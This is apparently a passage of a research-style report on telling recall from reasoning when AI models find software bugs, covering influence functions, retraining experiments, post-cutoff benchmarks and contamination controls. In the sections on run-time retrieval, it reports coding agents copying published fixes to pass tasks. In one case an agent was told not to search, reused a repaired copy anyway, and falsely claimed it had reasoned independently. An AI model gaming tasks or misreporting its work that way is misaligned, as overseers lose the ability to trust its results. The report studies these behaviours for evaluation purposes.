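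Ruis and colleagues looked at whether models answer reasoning questions by recalling the answers. They calculated the influence of 5 million documents on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of the line through two points.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger, although some of the answers were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions usually explained or carried out the same procedure with other numbers. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, while different factual questions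 mostly depended on different documents.

This difference suggests a test for bug reports. If a model recalled an old fix, that fix and its copies should strongly influence one report and have little effect on the rest. If the model had learned to flag `strcat` in general, thousands of documents should each slightly influence many reports.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, but it would be a much more serious possibility for an obscure security fix.

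### Influence on code and mathematics

Code mattered for the mathematical questions too. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that includes a large one for programmers, were ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the whole sample. Other sources of code were about twice as common. For the larger model, each of the 20 slope questions had a document among its top 100 that showed how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation.

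Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on chosen examples. They scored 17,000 worked solutions by their influence on a 7-billion-parameter model. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. They then replaced the easy mathematics problems with hard ones and the hard programming tasks with easy ones, and trained again.

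Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the first gain is about three more correct answers, and the second is about six more out of 400. These results concern which kinds of example are useful, not where any one piece of code came from.

The study's technique of splitting a file's influence into one term per token could be more useful for an audit. The split is possible because the loss on a file is a sum over its tokens. As with membership inference, an auditor could count only the terms for the lines that a fix added. This would measure the influence of the new lines as text to predict, but not their effect on how the model learned to predict the lines after them.

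### Two checks by retraining

Influence function scores can look plausible but be wrong, so the best evidence comes from removing data and retraining the model. Two studies from late 2026 did this. Both used grammar as a test case because a program can find most sentences that contain a given construction.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions could find training sentences whose effect was already known. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, then trained one model on all the training text and another on only the sentences without that property. If only the full model preferred the correct sentence in a test pair, it had presumably learned the property from the sentences withheld from the other model. The researchers then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores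 were among those withheld.

The models were of the GPT-2 type and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The scores cover a sample of about 5 million sentences. The table shows the best results of any influence method.

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | Up to 86% |
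| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | Up to 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | A capital city and its country | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | The same | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout. BM25 found the right sentences every time for reflexive pronouns, where searching for "himself" is enough. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

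These scores measure a sentence's influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one. For negatives and reflexives, measuring influence on the correct version alone worked much worse. An auditor should therefore compare the model's bug report with a nearly identical false one, for example by changing "the length is never checked" to "the length is always checked".

The sentences without the property were often still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". The method looked worse on facts. In the top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Very short fragments, such as a place and a date, also scored highly, probably because the method scales every gradient to the same length.

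Facts were also hard to remove. Among those with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model answered 20.5% correctly, and the model trained without the relevant sentences still answered 17.3% correctly. It could often guess the answer from other associations. An audit faces the same problem when a model can find a bug without the old fix, because the finding then depends little on that fix and any method has little to detect.

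In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead used influence functions to choose the data and then tested the choice. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in models with 67 million parameters, trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each pattern, they used rules to set aside sentences that directly contained it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and trained a new model from scratch.

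As a control, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. They repeated the experiment from five random starting points and tested every model on sentence pairs they had not used in the selection.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Compared with the original model, accuracy fell by a median of 11.4 points on the pattern whose influential sentences were removed, but only 0.3 points on the others. Removing sentences chosen by BM25, which ranks text by shared words, had less effect, so shared words can't explain the result.

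This is good evidence that influence functions can find important training data that a text search would miss. But Dai and colleagues point out that a successful removal doesn't show the scores predict the size of the effect. The largest losses also tended to be on patterns the original models had barely learned, where a small change in the data could easily change the answer.

The study required 270 models and about 5,700 GPU-hours. The median time per model was 23 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, even though each model had less than a hundredth of the parameters of the smaller model that Ruis and colleagues studied.

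### Faster tools

Software for these calculations has improved quickly. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that can run several methods on a model with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library. The speed test covered only 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each, so it shows that a large model fits in memory, but not that scoring trillions of tokens is practical.

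They also tested accuracy by continuing the training of GPT-2 on 512 short sequences, then repeating the run 50 times with a different sequence left out each time. The best method in the library ranked the effects of these removals with a correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be perfect. That method uses the updates made during training, not just the finished model. The task was unusually easy, though, because the run lasted just 16 steps and everything except the missing sequence stayed the same. When a developer retrains a model from a new random starting point, chance differences can easily hide the effect of one file.

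Two other methods avoid calculating a gradient for every training item:

- Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained a small network to predict influence rankings from the text alone. It was about 35 times as fast as gradient methods on a 4-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy fell sharply on kinds of data it had not trained on. It also learned from scores that leave out the Hessian.
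- Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reversed the question. They trained one copy of a model towards a given output and another away from it, then looked for the training texts whose loss differed most between the two. When they removed these texts and retrained, the loss on the output rose more than it did with three other methods. They checked this on only four outputs from a small model.

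Either method could narrow billions of files to a shortlist. Berdoz and colleagues' score ignores whether a text made the output more or less likely, so an auditor would need a second test to find out which effect a high-scoring text had.

### One of forty copies

All of these methods have trouble with copied code, and the problem can be far worse than in the earlier example of a fix with eight copies. Suppose that a fix exists in 40 identical copies, and that a model's chance of finding the related bug depends on how many of them, $k$, were in its training data:

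$$P(k)=60\%-30\%\times e^{-k/5}$$

The formula is invented, but it is realistic in that the model learns nearly everything from the first few copies and little from later ones.

| Copies in the training data | Chance of finding the bug |
|---|---|
| 40 | 60.0% |
| 39 | 60.0% |
| 20 | 59.5% |
| 5 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 35.4% |
| 0 | 30.0% |

Removing one copy lowers the chance by about 0.002 percentage points, which no experiment could detect. An auditor who measured each of the family's 40 copies separately and added up the results would get 0.09 points. Removing all 40 together lowers the chance by 30 points, more than 300 times as much.

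Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, observed a milder version of this in real models. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a model, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers. Some questions appeared once and others five times, with one word or part of a word changed in four of the five answers. They then calculated each record's counterfactual memorization, using loss to measure performance.

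The average influence was 1.41 for the unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far more closely, scoring 0.36 on a standard measure of text overlap, compared with 0.07 for the unique ones. A record can therefore have little influence of its own even when the model has learned its content well.

Influence scores can reveal that a record has near-copies. The most influential item had on average nine times the influence of the next for a unique record, but only 1.3 times for a record with near-copies. An auditor who sees several nearly equal scores at the top of a ranking should suspect a copy family.

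Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, offer a partial correction. The usual estimate for a group $S$ adds up its members' separate influences. They add a second term for how the members interact:

$$\hat{I}(S)=\frac{1}{n}\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2n^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S,\qquad u_S=\sum_{z\in S}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $f$ is a loss, so a positive value means that removing the group makes the output less likely. $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$, not of the training loss. For 40 identical copies, $u_S$ is 40 times as large as for one, so the first term is 40 times as large and the second 1,600 times. If the terms for a single copy were 0.001 and 0.0005, the family's total would be $0.04+0.80=0.84$, while the usual estimate would be 0.04.

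Heo and colleagues tested the formula by removing groups and retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. In all six, it ranked the groups' effects better than the usual sum did. The models were small classifiers, not language models, and a formula can rank effects correctly but still get their sizes wrong.

A second-order correction also fails when the model has learned a fix thoroughly. In the invented example, the slope and curvature at 40 copies are so close to zero that the corrected estimate is 0.4 points instead of 30. The finished model holds almost no information about what would happen without the whole family, so finding out requires training a model without it.

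### What an ancestry graph can add

Influence functions score files one at a time and have no record of which ones are copies. An auditor can get that record from the archives:

1. Look up the highest-scoring files by hash and group them into copy families. Ten high scores may turn out to be ten copies of one file.
2. Add up the scores within each family and rank the families. If a textbook page scores 1.0 and each of 40 copies of a fix scores 0.1, the page comes first among single items, but the fix comes first among families, with a total of 4.0.
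3. Split each family into flawed and repaired versions. A flawed file can also raise the probability of a correct bug report, simply by making the model familiar with the code.
4. Train small models with and without the repaired versions, including any edited copies that a search for similar fragments has found. Descriptions of the fix, such as advisories, have to go too.
5. Repeat the last step with an unrelated family that has about the same size, age and number of copies.

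The graph is most valuable in the fourth step, because removing only part of a family of copies makes dependence on that family look smaller than it is. In the invented example, if an auditor found and removed only 35 of the 40 copies, the chance of finding the bug would fall by 11 points instead of 30.

Dai and colleagues may have found an example of this. For five patterns, they also removed 60,000 of the sentences that directly contained the pattern. This did less damage than removing the influential sentences, possibly because many other direct examples remained.

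### Obstacles to using influence in an audit

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested whether an outside auditor without the model's weights could use a substitute model to attribute outputs to training data. This approach worked fairly well if the substitute had the same general architecture as the target, even if its size differed. It failed if the auditor didn't know the architecture, even when the substitute had learned to imitate the target's answers.

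All of these tests assumed full access to the training data, which is often hard to get. Even untrained models gave somewhat useful scores, which suggests that part of an influence score reflects how similarly any network of that type processes two texts, rather than what a particular model learned.

Bug-finding agents raise a further difficulty, because the formula needs a single output $f$. An agent may write thousands of words and run dozens of commands before it reports anything. By then, the probability of the report depends mostly on what the agent has just read. The training data may have mattered more at an earlier step, when the agent decided which function to examine. An auditor could instead let $f$ be the probability that a run finds the bug, and estimate its gradient from many runs:

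$$\nabla f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t}\nabla\log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

$R$ is 1 if the run finds the bug and 0 otherwise, $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, and $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to then. The estimate covers the whole run, but it is very noisy when runs are long or successes are rare.

Auditing more findings also takes more computation. Ruis and colleagues could hold the gradients of about 80 questions in memory at once. At that rate, Anthropic's 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities would take more than 360 passes over the training data. A stored index like TrackStar's avoids the repeated passes but requires compressing the gradients.

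After a model has learned from public text, developers also train it in other ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the successful attempts. A fix from the earlier stage might help a model find its first few bugs, and the rewards might then strengthen the habits that led to them. To measure the fix's full influence, an auditor would have to trace it through both stages, since a model trained without the fix would have made different attempts and earned different rewards. Ruis and colleagues left out even ordinary fine-tuning. Liu, Zhou and colleagues designed their library to record gradients during reinforcement learning, but they tested its accuracy only on continued training with ordinary text.

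Influence scores are poor evidence about licences or credit, because a file can influence the model's output without sharing any text with it, and a file that the model copied may have almost no influence of its own. Matching text and a record of descent are more useful for these questions.

For the FreeBSD bug, Anthropic could show the model the flawed function and compare the probabilities it assigns to two sentences, one saying that the code never checks the credential's length and the other saying that it does. Anthropic could then calculate how much the whole family of Kerberos advisories and repaired files influenced the difference, and do the same for advisories about unrelated buffer overflows. A much higher score for the Kerberos family would be evidence that the model drew on that fix. A similar score would be harder to interpret, because the model may have learned such a widely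 copied advisory so thoroughly that even the combined influence of the copies would be too small to detect.

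## Can tests on the model separate recall from reasoning?

Anyone who can run a model can test it, even without its weights or training data. The tester changes what the model sees, for example by renaming everything in the code, and checks whether the model still finds the bug. The aim is to distinguish recalling the flaw from reasoning, or working it out from the code itself.

| Test | A model that relies on recall | A model that reasons from the code |
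|---|---|---|
| Use bugs that became public after the cutoff | Finds far fewer of them | Finds about as many |
| Rename and rearrange the code | Does much worse | Does about as well |
| Repair the code | May still report the flaw | Stops reporting it |
| Withhold the code | Can still name the right file or flaw | Can only guess |
| Ask about the published advisory | Can describe it | May know nothing about it |

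Real models do both, sometimes in the same run, so the results are usually a matter of degree.

### Run-time retrieval comes first

An agent can pass most of these tests by looking up the fix during the task. Cursor, which sells coding agents, and Endor Labs, which sells security tools, have measured how often agents do this on tasks with a public fix. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject.

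In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes Cursor's audit of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. A second model read the full record of each run without knowing whether the agent's fix had passed its tests. In 57% of the runs, it judged that the agent had found the accepted fix or the fixed file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, the agent had searched the project's history for the later commit with the fix. Of the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer.

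Cursor then deleted the project history and blocked all network access except software package downloads. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The agent retrieved a fix and succeeded on about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved), but blocking retrieval lowered the success rate by only 14 points. This suggests the agent could probably have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix. It may have reasoned its way to a fix or recalled one from training, since blocking retrieval doesn't change the model's weights.

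Jain doesn't report how often the auditing model was wrong. The size of the gap also depended on the prompt, and agents looked for the answer more often when told to work without stopping.

Even a sealed workspace can contain clues that a bug has already been fixed. In one task about the program jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy on the test machine. That copy already had the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that someone had solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

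*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) gives a clearer example from Endor Labs. The instructions told Claude Opus 4.8 not to search the web or the project's history for the fix to a flaw in Mako, a Python library. The agent found a repaired copy of Mako installed for testing and read the function there. It wrote that this copy confirmed what it had "reasoned out independently", then reproduced the function character for character, including a comment. The record of the run contained none of that reasoning, so an agent's own account of where it got an idea is poor evidence.

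### Bugs from after the cutoff

A model can't recall a fix written after its training data ended. If it finds bugs fixed after that cutoff about as often as bugs fixed before it, recall of published fixes probably explains little of its success.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested this on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets an hour to write a working attack against a simulated copy of the blockchain. At least one of the ten models tested succeeded on 207 of the contracts, or 51%.

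The models succeeded on 19 (56%) of the 34 attacks that took place after their cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, succeeded on 13 of the 20 that took place after June 2025. With only 20 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. Attacks from different years may also differ in difficulty. But the models' success rate didn't drop sharply, as it should have if they had mainly been repeating published attacks.

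The improvement over time is also hard to explain by recall. The best agents' success rate on these newer attacks rose from 2% to 56% in one year, even though none of the models should have seen the attacks in training.

The weakness of this test is that it uses the dates of the attacks, and the vulnerable code may be older. An attack in July 2025 may have hit a contract that had been public since 2023. The contract's programmer may also have copied the faulty function from an older contract whose flaw was already well known. Xiao and colleagues accept that some risk of contamination remains.

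The researchers therefore ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts from after the cutoff that had no known vulnerabilities. Both agents found the same two flaws, and exploiting them in simulation yielded $3,694. In one contract, a function for calculating rewards lacked the keyword that would have made it read-only, so each call gave the caller extra tokens. In the other, anyone could withdraw fees by entering their own address as the recipient.

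Nobody had reported either flaw in those contracts. That makes them new, but either function could still descend from an older one that somebody had repaired. An ancestry search can check for this. Suppose that a model finds 30 of 50 bugs from after its cutoff, and that the search sorts them as follows:

| | Bugs | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| An ancestor had a public fix before the cutoff | 20 | 16 (80%) |
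| No such fix turned up | 30 | 14 (47%) |

The overall rate of 60% overstates how well the model does when it has no old fix to recall, and 47% is the better estimate. But the gap between the two groups doesn't measure recall, because flaws that other people have already found and fixed may be easier.

Archives allow a fairer comparison. A tester could collect newly reported bugs with a fixed ancestor, then compare those whose ancestor was fixed in the year before the cutoff with those whose ancestor was fixed in the year after. The two groups should be alike in most other ways. If the model found 60% of the first group and 45% of the second, exposure to the fixes would be the likely reason. As in the proposed FreeBSD experiment, the tester would need about 170 cases in each group to detect such a difference.

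Cutoffs are also gradual, and a developer may add newer material in later stages of training. Leaving out the bugs closest to the cutoff would help, but it would shrink the sample.

### Tasks without the code

If a model can locate a bug without seeing the program, it must already contain information about the program. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of a bug report and asked which files a programmer would have to change. They compared SWE-Bench-Verified with BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, two other sets of tasks from popular Python projects. The SWE-rebench tasks are from 2025, after the models' cutoff, which the researchers give as November 2024.

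The results for Claude 3.5 were as follows, and those for Claude 3.7 were similar:

| Tasks | Number | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 500 | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12% | 34% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the models had probably seen many of the SWE-Bench-Verified tasks in training. They also cite a test by Liang and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3 named the right files for 76% of SWE-bench tasks, while no model exceeded 53% on projects outside that benchmark.

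The fivefold gap in the third column probably exaggerates the effect. When a fix changes only one file, naming every file is the same as naming at least one. The two columns differ by 8 points for SWE-Bench-Verified and by 31 for BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox fixes change more files, making it harder to name them all. The researchers also repeated the test with a list of the project's file names. Claude 3.5 then named at least one right file for 84% of SWE-Bench-Verified tasks and 87% of January 2025 tasks, so the gap disappeared by that measure.

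The last column of the table is better evidence. Given only the bug report, the model named a correct file about twice as often for SWE-Bench-Verified as for the other sets. But it could have remembered how the projects arrange their files without knowing the fixes. The BeetleBox projects, such as Ansible and Apache Airflow, are popular too, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bug reports from the same projects, from before and after the cutoff, would make a better comparison because the model would know the file layout equally well in both cases.

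Benchmark tests sometimes accidentally provide another sign of recall. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests pass only if the solution includes a function with a particular name. A correct solution doesn't need that function, so many valid solutions fail. A model that uses the right name has either guessed it or recalled the original fix. Testing models whose training data ends before the fix would show how easy the name is to guess.

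For bug finding, the matching test is to give the model only a program's name and version and ask where the program has a vulnerability. A specific, correct answer would have to come from memory.

### What does the model remember when asked?

A more direct test is to ask the model about the known bug. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) included this test. Logic bugs make a program break a rule it should follow, usually without crashing. Pogorelec (2026) describes the study's design in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*.

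The researchers chose 21 logic bugs made public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database program SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, and four in compression programs (three in zstd and one in Brotli). The model got the source code from before the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input made the old and repaired versions of the program give different results. They ran each method three times per bug.

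The model had to infer the broken rule from the code in the blind trials, but the researchers told it the rule in the informed trials. With Claude Mythos 5, the two best methods were code review by an agent and informal proofs, in which the model tries to prove that the program obeys its rules and looks for places where the proof fails.

| Method | Found in blind trials | Found in informed trials |
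|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

All 21 fixes were public, so the model could have learned them in training even though they were withheld from the workspace. To check, the researchers asked each model about all the bugs without showing it the code. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remembered some of the bugs.

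Newer models are harder to compare with older ones because they are more capable but also have later cutoffs, so they may have trained on more of the fixes. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Opus 5.5 found 13 and Mythos 5.2 found 15. The fairest way to report such scores is to separate the bugs each model can recall from those it can't. Suppose a model can recall six of the 21 bugs, and it finds five of those six and ten of the other 15. Its success rate is 83% on the first group and 67% on the second. Most of its success would then not depend on anything it could state from memory, although 21 bugs are too few to measure the difference between the two rates well.

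The models also found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these programs. Antipov reports that 189 were already known or fixed and that Anthropic is reporting the other 127 to the developers. Faisal (2026) gives the same figures in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*. So about 60% of these extra findings were not new, as one would expect in old code. The models could have found any of the 189 through recall, fresh reasoning or both. The 127 are new to their own projects, but some might already have been fixed in another project that the code came from.

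The researchers separately looked for unknown bugs in current software. They found more than 100 in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small add-on programs (eBPF programs) are safe, and several dozen in the compiler for the programming language Rust. One of the Rust bugs was more than seven years old and still open on 3 December, so no model could have recalled a fix for it. But Faisal also reports that about 178 similar issues are open in Rust, and a model trained on public discussions of such issues could have learned what kind of program to try.

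A model that says it doesn't know a bug may still have it in its weights. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study of general knowledge by researchers at Google and the Technion. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had 95% to 98% of the tested facts in their weights but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer reasoning recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models couldn't state directly.

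A failed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned about the bug. The tester should ask in several ways and let the model think at length. The study also shows that long thinking doesn't prove that the model reasoned from the code, since some of that thinking may help it recall what it learned.

A correct answer may not show that the model remembers the advisory. The question may reveal too much, for instance by naming the flawed function, so that the model only has to guess a common mistake. Asking about invented bugs in similar functions would show how often it makes up a plausible answer. Even a clear memory of the advisory only shows that the model saw it, since the model might have found the bug anyway.

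### Renamed and repaired code

Renaming the variables, functions and files in a program removes many of the cues that a model could use to recall an old fix. Deleting comments and copyright notices removes more, as does splitting or rearranging functions. Compagna proposes such changes for future versions of the security tasks that Endor Labs uses, but presents no results with them.

Renaming can also hurt a model that reasons, because good names explain what code does. A programmer would struggle too if `credential_length` became `x7`. The new names should be equally informative, and the tester needs a second group of bugs for comparison, such as bugs from after the cutoff with no fixed ancestor. With invented numbers:

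| | Original code | Renamed code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs with an old public fix | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| New bugs with no known ancestor | 55% | 45% | −10 points |

Losing the names lowers the score by about 10 points in both groups. The further 10-point drop in the first row is evidence of recall. The absence of a further drop would be weaker evidence against recall, because a model that learned the idea of a bug from an advisory can apply it to code with any names.

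It isn't always possible to make variants as hard as the original. *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that the company chose its contamination checks partly by whether it could make such variants. For programming tasks, it instead had a Claude model compare each patch with the reference solution and score how likely the patch was to have been memorized.

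A patched control uses the repaired version of the same code. Suppose a model reports the flaw in 80% of runs on the flawed version and 70% on the repaired one. The repair has then made little difference to its reports. The model may be recalling an old advisory, or it may flag any code that looks similar. Running the model on similar but safe code that has never had an advisory would help distinguish these explanations.

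If the model reports the flaw in only 5% of runs on the repaired version, it has probably detected the repair. But a model that memorized both versions could produce the same result, so passing this test doesn't rule out recall.

A more demanding control is to repair the code differently from the published fix. In the FreeBSD case, enlarging the buffer would make the code safe even without the length check, but a model that relied on the 2007 advisory might still flag the missing check. Anthropic's logic-bug study had repaired versions of all its programs but used them to score the inputs, not as this kind of control.

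### Copied details in the output

Endor Labs looked for recall in the code that agents wrote. Its tasks are based on security fixes in open-source projects, and its rules forbid agents from reusing an existing fix from any source. Compagna reports 182 confirmed violations across a range of agents and models. Reviewers attributed 137 of them to recall from training and six to fixed copies of the code in the workspace. Most of the rest involved project history or the web.

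The strongest signs of recall were details that the agent had no way to work out from the task:

- comments hundreds of characters long that matched the original fix word for word
- spelling mistakes and odd phrases from the original
- the exact names of configuration settings
- CVE numbers that didn't appear in the prompt

In one case, an agent repairing part of the Plone publishing system reproduced the original fix's comments about which types of file a browser may display and which it must download. This suggests recall, because two programmers could easily write the same check but would be very unlikely to explain it in the same sentences.

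This is convincing evidence that models recall some fixes, but how often they do so is less clear. The signs appear only when recall is close to word for word, so reviewers would miss a model that remembered the idea of a fix and wrote its own code. The reviewers may also have seen recall where there was none. Applying the same review to fixes made after a model's training cutoff would show how often reviewers make this mistake, since the model could not have recalled those fixes.

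Endor Labs counts recalled solutions as failures. After it adopted this rule and corrected its scoring of the security tests, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved securely in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. The 14.5% figure could be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks whose solutions it recalled even if it had never seen the fix.

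An auditor can search a bug report for function names, constants or CVE numbers that belong to an ancestor and don't occur in the code under test. Bug reports contain fewer such details than patches do.

### Handing over the fix on purpose

Security researchers often start from a known flaw and look for others like it, a method called variant analysis. The Ghostscript search that Carlini and colleagues describe was similar, except that the agent found the old fix itself. If the person running the search supplies the fix, the source of the idea is known. The finding can still be new, but it supports only the narrower claim that the model can apply a known fix elsewhere.

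Handing over the fix can also serve as a test for recall. The tester runs the model many times without the old fix in the prompt and many times with it:

- If success rises from 45% to 85%, the model can't have been making full use of the fix in the first set of runs. It may not have seen the fix in training, or it may have failed to recall it.
- If success stays near 80% in both, the model either knew the fix already or didn't need it.

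Only the first result provides much evidence about recall. Anthropic's logic-bug study contains a similar comparison, because the rule that the researchers supplied in the informed trials is part of what a model would learn from seeing a fix. Code review found 20 bugs with the rule and 11 without it, so for at least nine of the bugs, Mythos 5 didn't recall enough in the blind trials to find them. The rule may have worked partly by reminding the model of a fix it had seen.

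### Do other models find the same bugs?

If several models independently report the same bug, they may all have learned about it from the same source. Lang (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the oss-security mailing list, that Red Hat was receiving duplicate reports from independent groups that used language models. The duplicates arrived while the first report was still under embargo, when maintainers keep a flaw secret until they have a fix.

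In the same discussion, Bachmeyer argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public. Another participant, writing for an AI company, had seen little evidence of duplicates and had sent about a dozen reports to one large project without being told that any was a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer AI-generated reports that they reject.

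A test by the security company Echo suggests the opposite. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three open-source projects. Echo removed repeats and false alarms from the 446 findings, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one.

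This looks like evidence that the models weren't drawing on a common source, but chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the projects contain 283 flaws and that each model has a 17% chance of finding any given one, independently of the other models. If $p$ is that chance, the expected numbers are

$$283\times 3p(1-p)^2\approx 99,\qquad 283\times 3p^2(1-p)\approx 20,\qquad 283\times p^3\approx 1$$

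for one, two and three models. Echo's figures were 100, 20 and 1. I chose 283 and 17% to fit the data, so the match doesn't show that the models really searched independently. It does show that a small overlap needs no special explanation when each model finds only a small share of the flaws. Even two runs of the same model might overlap little, and Echo's result would be easier to interpret with that comparison.

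The duplicates at Red Hat are just as ambiguous. The groups may have used the same model, in which case the overlap is not evidence about different models, or the flaws may have been easy to find. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports two studies in which small open models reproduced most of the vulnerability analyses that Anthropic had showcased. As in AISLE's test on the FreeBSD bug, the models may have succeeded because the bugs were easy or because they shared training data.

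People also sometimes find the same flaw as a model. Four days after an agent in the smart-contract study found that anyone could withdraw fees from one contract, a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that Google also found a flaw that an Anthropic model had discovered in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware.

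Overlap between models' findings would be more informative if a tester first sorted the bugs by ancestry. Shared recall should make models agree more often on bugs with an old public fix than on equally difficult bugs without one. The tester would also have to run each model several times to measure how consistent its findings are between runs.

### Signs inside the network

None of these tests examine the model's internal computations. With access to the weights, researchers can also look for signs of recall in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. SERSEM, which won the 2026 competition on recognising training files, used activations to estimate whether a model had trained on a file. It did not test whether the model was using that file to answer a prompt.

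Hong and colleagues (2025) came closer to answering the second question in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared a model's activations on questions that mostly require memory with those on questions that mostly require reasoning, and found a direction that separated the two. Pushing the activations along this direction changed how well the model reasoned. A tester could in principle measure where an agent's activations lie along it when the agent identifies a bug. But the direction separates kinds of question, so a high "memory" reading might mean that the model was remembering how C's `strcat` works rather than the bug itself.

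Another approach examines the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Influence functions also use curvature. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo and colleagues divided a model's weights into components and ranked them by their average curvature over many texts. A component used for many texts has high average curvature, while one that stores a single passage has low average curvature because it hardly affects the loss on other texts. Removing the low-curvature components greatly reduced the model's ability to recite training text and left its logical reasoning largely intact.

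The same edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source text. The components that store memorized passages therefore seem to overlap with those that do some calculations. If an edited model failed to find a bug, it might have lost a skill needed to find it rather than a memory of it.

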